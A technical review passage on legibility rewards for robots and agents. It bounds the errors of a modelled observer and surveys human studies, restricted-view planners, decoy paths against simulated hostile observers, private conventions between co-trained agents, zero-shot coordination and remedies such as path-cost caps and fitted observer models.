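Sane and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between the two beliefs. For each action, take the logarithm of its likelihood under the model and under the real observer, and find the goal for which these differ most. Let ε be the largest such difference at any step. If the two beliefs start out equal, then after k steps

Σ |b_model(g) − b_real(g)| ≤ 2kε.

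The proof has three steps. First, k Bayesian updates give the same belief as one update with the summed log-likelihoods. Second, each of the k log-likelihoods is wrong by at most ε, so their sum is wrong by at most kε. Third, if each input of a softmax changes by at most δ, its outputs change by at most 2δ in total. In the paper, the errors arise because the agent misjudges what the observer can see, but the argument works for any error in the likelihoods.

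In the example, ε is ln 4, or 1.39, so the bound after one step is 2.8. This rules nothing out, because two probability distributions cannot differ by more than 2 in total. The bound is more useful when the errors are small. The next table compares it with the largest gap that can occur when ε = 0.1, which means likelihoods that are wrong by about 10%.

| Steps | Bound, 2kε | Largest possible gap, 2 tanh(kε/2) |
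|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.52 |

The factor of 2 is therefore unnecessary, and the bound can be tightened to kε. Even so, ten steps with 10% errors are enough for the modelled observer to give the true exit a probability of 0.73 while the real observer gives it 0.27.

The bonus depends on the logarithm of the belief. Sane and colleagues give a limit of 2kε/b_min on the error in this logarithm, where b_min is the smallest probability that either belief gives to any goal. With k = 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and b_min = 0.01, that is 200 nats. A shorter argument gives a limit of 2kε, or 2 nats, because the log-belief in the true goal is a sum of log-likelihoods minus the logarithm of a normalising total, and each of these two terms is wrong by at most kε. But with four exits the agent can earn at most 1.39 nats in the whole episode, so 10% errors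 could still reverse the sign of its total bonus.

Errors that vary at random from step to step mostly cancel, but a mistaken belief about a wall biases every step the same way. Training increases the error, because the agent looks for the actions with the highest modelled bonus, and the model tends to overestimate the bonus for those actions.

### People watching robots

Dragan and Srinivasa met this problem when they optimised their legibility score for a robot reaching for one of two goals. The score kept rising as the path swung further from the rival goal, and they proved that in such a scene it never reaches a maximum. They suspected that people would stop understanding the path if it swung too far, so they capped its cost and tested seven caps, from zero (the direct path) to 320.

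The experiment used 297 responses from 320 people recruited online. Each person watched one slow video of a moving point and stopped it when they were confident of the goal. Earlier correct answers scored higher. Every cap of 20 or more gave significantly better scores than the direct path. The average score peaked at a cap of 40 and did not fall significantly after that, though with the largest caps people either guessed at once or waited until the end.

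A second study therefore showed 90 people the first half of the path. Confidence, adjusted for wrong answers, was lower at a cap of 320 than at 40. The printed p-value for this comparison, 0.45, seems to be missing a zero, because the test statistic corresponds to a value below 0.05. At 320, people were also much more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither goal.

An observer with a fixed list of goals can't give that last answer. Suppose a strange detour has probability 0.02 if the goal is B and 0.002 if it is C. With only these two goals, the observer ignores how unlikely the move is under both, and its belief in B rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Now add a third explanation, that the robot is doing something else, with an initial probability of 0.05 and a 0.25 probability of producing this move. The belief in B then falls from 0.475 to 0.41, and the belief in "something else" rises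 to 0.54.

Legible motion can still help when people work with a robot instead of watching a video. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person fetched ingredients of the matching colour. Each person worked with every type of motion, in a balanced order. When two cups stood close together, people identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with efficient, predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups stood far apart, there was no difference.

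The saving in total task time was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.27). On video, some people who had guessed correctly looked back at the robot to check before carrying on. A model that tracks only the observer's belief would not account for this delay. With 18 people, the study could also easily have missed a modest real saving.

*Guess what I'm doing* reports a larger study, in which people guessed the goal correctly more often with legible policies than with efficient ones. Each of 150 people saw ten videos of one type, with six possible goals. Average confidence was 6.08 out of 7 with legible policies and 5.78 with efficient ones. The legible group's recorded response time was also 2.5 seconds shorter, but part of that difference comes from its higher accuracy, because the researchers recorded a wrong answer as taking the full length of the video. The participants only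 watched, so the study doesn't show that a team would work faster with legible policies.

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot's motion reveals its guess about what the user wants. In two studies, one with 20 people in simulation and one with 15 using a real arm, users understood the robot's guess better and had to steer less than with ordinary assistance. The method interprets the robot's movements with a model of how the user would act, and that model seems to have been accurate enough for reaching tasks.

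The modelled observer may also be inferring something the real observer doesn't need to know. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied people and a robot meeting head-on in a hallway. A pedestrian there hardly needs to be told the robot's destination, which is obvious from its direction, but does need to know which side it will pass on. In a study with 45 people, those who met a robot that signalled its passing side walked more smoothly, and found the robot more competent and less demanding, than those who met one that signalled its destination. The effect was clearest when the robot kept updating the side it signalled. A bonus computed over destinations would have rewarded the less useful motion here.

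A second study also had 45 participants, some of whom were distracted. Goyal and colleagues model distraction much like a low rationality parameter. Legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently improve.

### Restricted views

The observer may also understand how the robot plans but see its movements poorly. Nikolaidis and colleagues projected the robot's path and the possible goals onto the observer's image plane and measured the path's efficiency there. Swinging the arm to the right is easy to see from above but almost invisible from the side. From the side, the more distant of two bottles appears higher, so exaggerating the movement upwards works better. The paths they compared had the same cost and duration, so an advantage could not come from a longer detour.

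In a study with 196 responses, people watched a moving point from the side, and the adapted path scored significantly higher. Both paths lost some of their advantage late in the motion, because the point moved down and several people thought it was changing goals. Across 278 responses from two viewpoints, people guessed a simulated robot arm's goal correctly 20% of the time when the planner assumed an all-seeing observer and 44% when it used the real viewpoint. If the arm had two candidate objects, as in the paper's other scenes, random guessing would have scored 50%, so both motions would have been misleading, though the adapted one less so.

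When an obstacle hides part of the path, exaggerating the motion behind it doesn't help the observer infer the goal. A planner that accounts for the obstacle goes straight while hidden and makes detours only where the observer can see them. In a test with 94 responses, this planner steered a moving point past a small window in the obstacle, and people understood the goal better than when the planner ignored the obstacle and missed the window. A designer can apply the same idea to the KL bonus by updating the modelled belief only with what the observer could have seen.

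A simulation in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* shows that a path optimised for the wrong observer can score worse than a straight one. An exaggerated path, optimised for an observer with a full view, scored 0.333 with an observer who could see only part of the area, because it curved out of sight. The straight path scored 0.440 and a path planned for the restricted view scored 0.452, so most of the benefit came from staying visible.

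### Friendly and hostile observers

The same paper deals with audiences that include both friends and enemies. Its planner, DUBIOUS, gives enemies negative weights. Its plans can lead enemies towards a decoy goal or keep the agent out of their sight.

With one friend and one enemy whose fields of view partly overlapped, the straight path scored 0.438 for both. Avoiding the enemy raised the friend's score to 0.540 and lowered the enemy's to zero. The decoy scored 0.539 for the friend but 0.294 for the enemy. The zero overstates the success a little, because the planner assigns zero probability to every goal if the observer has seen nothing, whereas a real enemy would still have its initial guess.

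The agent can avoid an observer only if it can move out of that observer's view. When one observer's view lay entirely inside the other's, the friend did worse than with a straight path. The friend's score fell from 0.431 to 0.390 when the planner gave the friend more weight, and from 0.442 to 0.369 when it gave the enemy more. A friend and an enemy who see the same step and interpret it the same way learn the same thing from it. All of these observers are simulated and stand still. The paper points out that a real enemy could learn to recognise a repeated trick.

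### Private codes

Partners who train together can have the opposite problem, a belief model that fits them perfectly but fits nobody else. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a grid with exits due north, east, south and west, while the program keeps retraining the observer's recogniser on the agent's behaviour. Any of the 24 ways to assign a different first step to each exit can serve as a code, so a step north could mean the west exit. If the trained recogniser gives 0.97 to the indicated exit and 0.01 to each of the others, the agent earns 1.36 nats at the first step, whichever code the pair uses.

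Suppose the agent works with an observer from another pair that settled on a code at random. On average, this observer picks the right exit one time in four, the same as guessing, but it is confident every time. Its average divergence is 3.5 nats, compared with 1.39 for an observer that ignores the agent. A penalty for wasted moves favours the natural code, in which the agent steps towards its exit. But a pair that has learned another code may stay with it, because an agent that changes its first step will confuse a partner still using the old code.

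Research on *zero-shot coordination*, in which agents must cooperate with partners they have never met, addresses this problem. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with ten levers. Two players earn 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, or 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine. When players from different pairs meet, they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They could have earned 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, which stands out because its payoff is different.

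Other-play trains each agent with a partner whose view of the task has its interchangeable parts randomly relabelled, so conventions that depend on arbitrary labels stop working. In the compass grid, this would mean rotating or reflecting one partner's view at random, which breaks 22 of the 24 codes. The two that still work are stepping towards the exit and stepping directly away from it, and the penalty for wasted moves favours the first. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored higher with independently trained partners than agents trained by ordinary self-play did, and early results with human players also favoured other-play.

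*Off-Belief Learning* (2021), by Hu and colleagues, trains each agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy had produced them, which prevents the pair from developing their own code as they train together. In Hanabi, independently trained agents then played almost as well with one another as with their training partners. A fixed softmax observer similarly protects the KL bonus from such codes. Off-belief learning usually starts from a policy that acts at random, which works in Hanabi because the rules require every hint to be true. But in a grid, a random walker's steps carry no information about its goal, so the fixed policy has to be one that pursues goals.

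### Observers who know they are being shown something

People behave differently when they demonstrate a task for someone else than when they just do it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled the demonstrator as choosing actions according to how well an observer would infer the goal from them. In two experiments, people asked to teach changed their behaviour as the model predicted. Standard algorithms that infer goals from behaviour learned better from these demonstrations, even though they assumed that the demonstrator was only doing the task.

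*Guess what I'm doing* found something similar with artificial teachers. After five unconnected examples of a legible policy, a learner identified the goal about 80% of the time. It needed seven examples of the efficient policy to do as well. When the learner saw complete routes instead, the difference between the two policies was not significant. An observer can therefore benefit without knowing that the agent is showing it something.

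An observer who knows the agent is trying to help will draw further conclusions, including from the signals it doesn't give. Suppose the shortest routes to B and C start in the same way, and only B also has a longer, unmistakable route. If the agent takes the shared route, an observer who expects only efficiency keeps its belief in B at 0.5. An observer who expects help reasons that an agent heading for B would have taken the clear route, say, 80% of the time, so its belief in B falls to 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. If the goal is B, this observer's divergence rises by 1.10 nats at a step where the modelled observer, who expects efficiency, produces neither a bonus nor a penalty. An agent that signals only some of the time can therefore mislead a partner who has come to rely on its signals.

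It isn't clear how often people reason like this about robots. In the tea study, one person compared the start of the legible motion to pointing. But when Dragan and colleagues asked whether the robot could reason about making its goal easier to predict, participants gave nearly the same average rating for legible motion (5.27) as for predictable motion (5.11). Most participants seem to have used the motion to infer the goal without thinking the robot meant it as a signal.

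### Remedies

The best-tested remedy is to limit the detour. Dragan and Srinivasa's studies support capping the cost of the whole path, and suggest setting the cap by testing people to find where further exaggeration stops helping. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) describes the cap as an approximation to giving the observer a "something else" hypothesis. A designer can also add that hypothesis directly to the list of goals. In the earlier example, the strange detour would then lose the agent 0.14 nats instead of earning it 0.60. The designer still has to choose a prior probability for "something else".

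Another remedy is to fit the likelihoods to people. Dragan notes that observers differ in how they expect a robot to move, and proposes learning those expectations from the observer's own demonstrations. For simple robots, an algorithm can use the demonstrations to infer the cost function the person seems to be minimising. This is too difficult for robots with many joints, so Dragan instead adapts individual demonstrations to new situations. Other researchers train a network on people's guesses, and *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) mentions such observer models as an established approach.

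With the softmax model, the designer could show people short pieces of behaviour, ask them to name the goal, and choose the λ that makes their answers most probable. The examples should include the trained agent's own detours, since efficient motion alone provides no data on the moves that the bonus encourages. People's expectations also change as they get used to a robot, so the designer may need to refit λ. Asking people afterwards whether they expected the motion is a poor substitute for this fitting. In the tea study, people rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the efficient one, apparently because it had been easier to work with. When a follow-up study asked 16 people to imagine the motion first, they chose the efficient one about 70% of the time.

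A designer who can't tell which observer the agent will meet can train it with several. If the agent in the opening example is equally likely to meet either observer, the two steps to the left lose 0.14 nats on average, so it has a reason to look for a route that both understand. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested a general form of this idea in a cooking game. They trained an agent with a varied population of partners, including earlier and less skilled versions of each. It scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play did, and people preferred working with it. The experiment had no legibility bonus, so it supports training with varied partners but doesn't show how much that would improve this particular reward.

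Whichever remedy the designer chooses, the test should use observers that played no part in computing the reward. An easy way to do this is to swap partners between separately trained pairs, which exposes private codes. Swapping won't reveal an error that all the pairs share, such as a wrong λ or an assumption that the observer sees everything. Finding those errors requires human observers, and many methods have not been tested with them. For example, *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports only simulated reaching tasks and leaves human participants to future work. The test should also record when the team finishes, as the tea study did.
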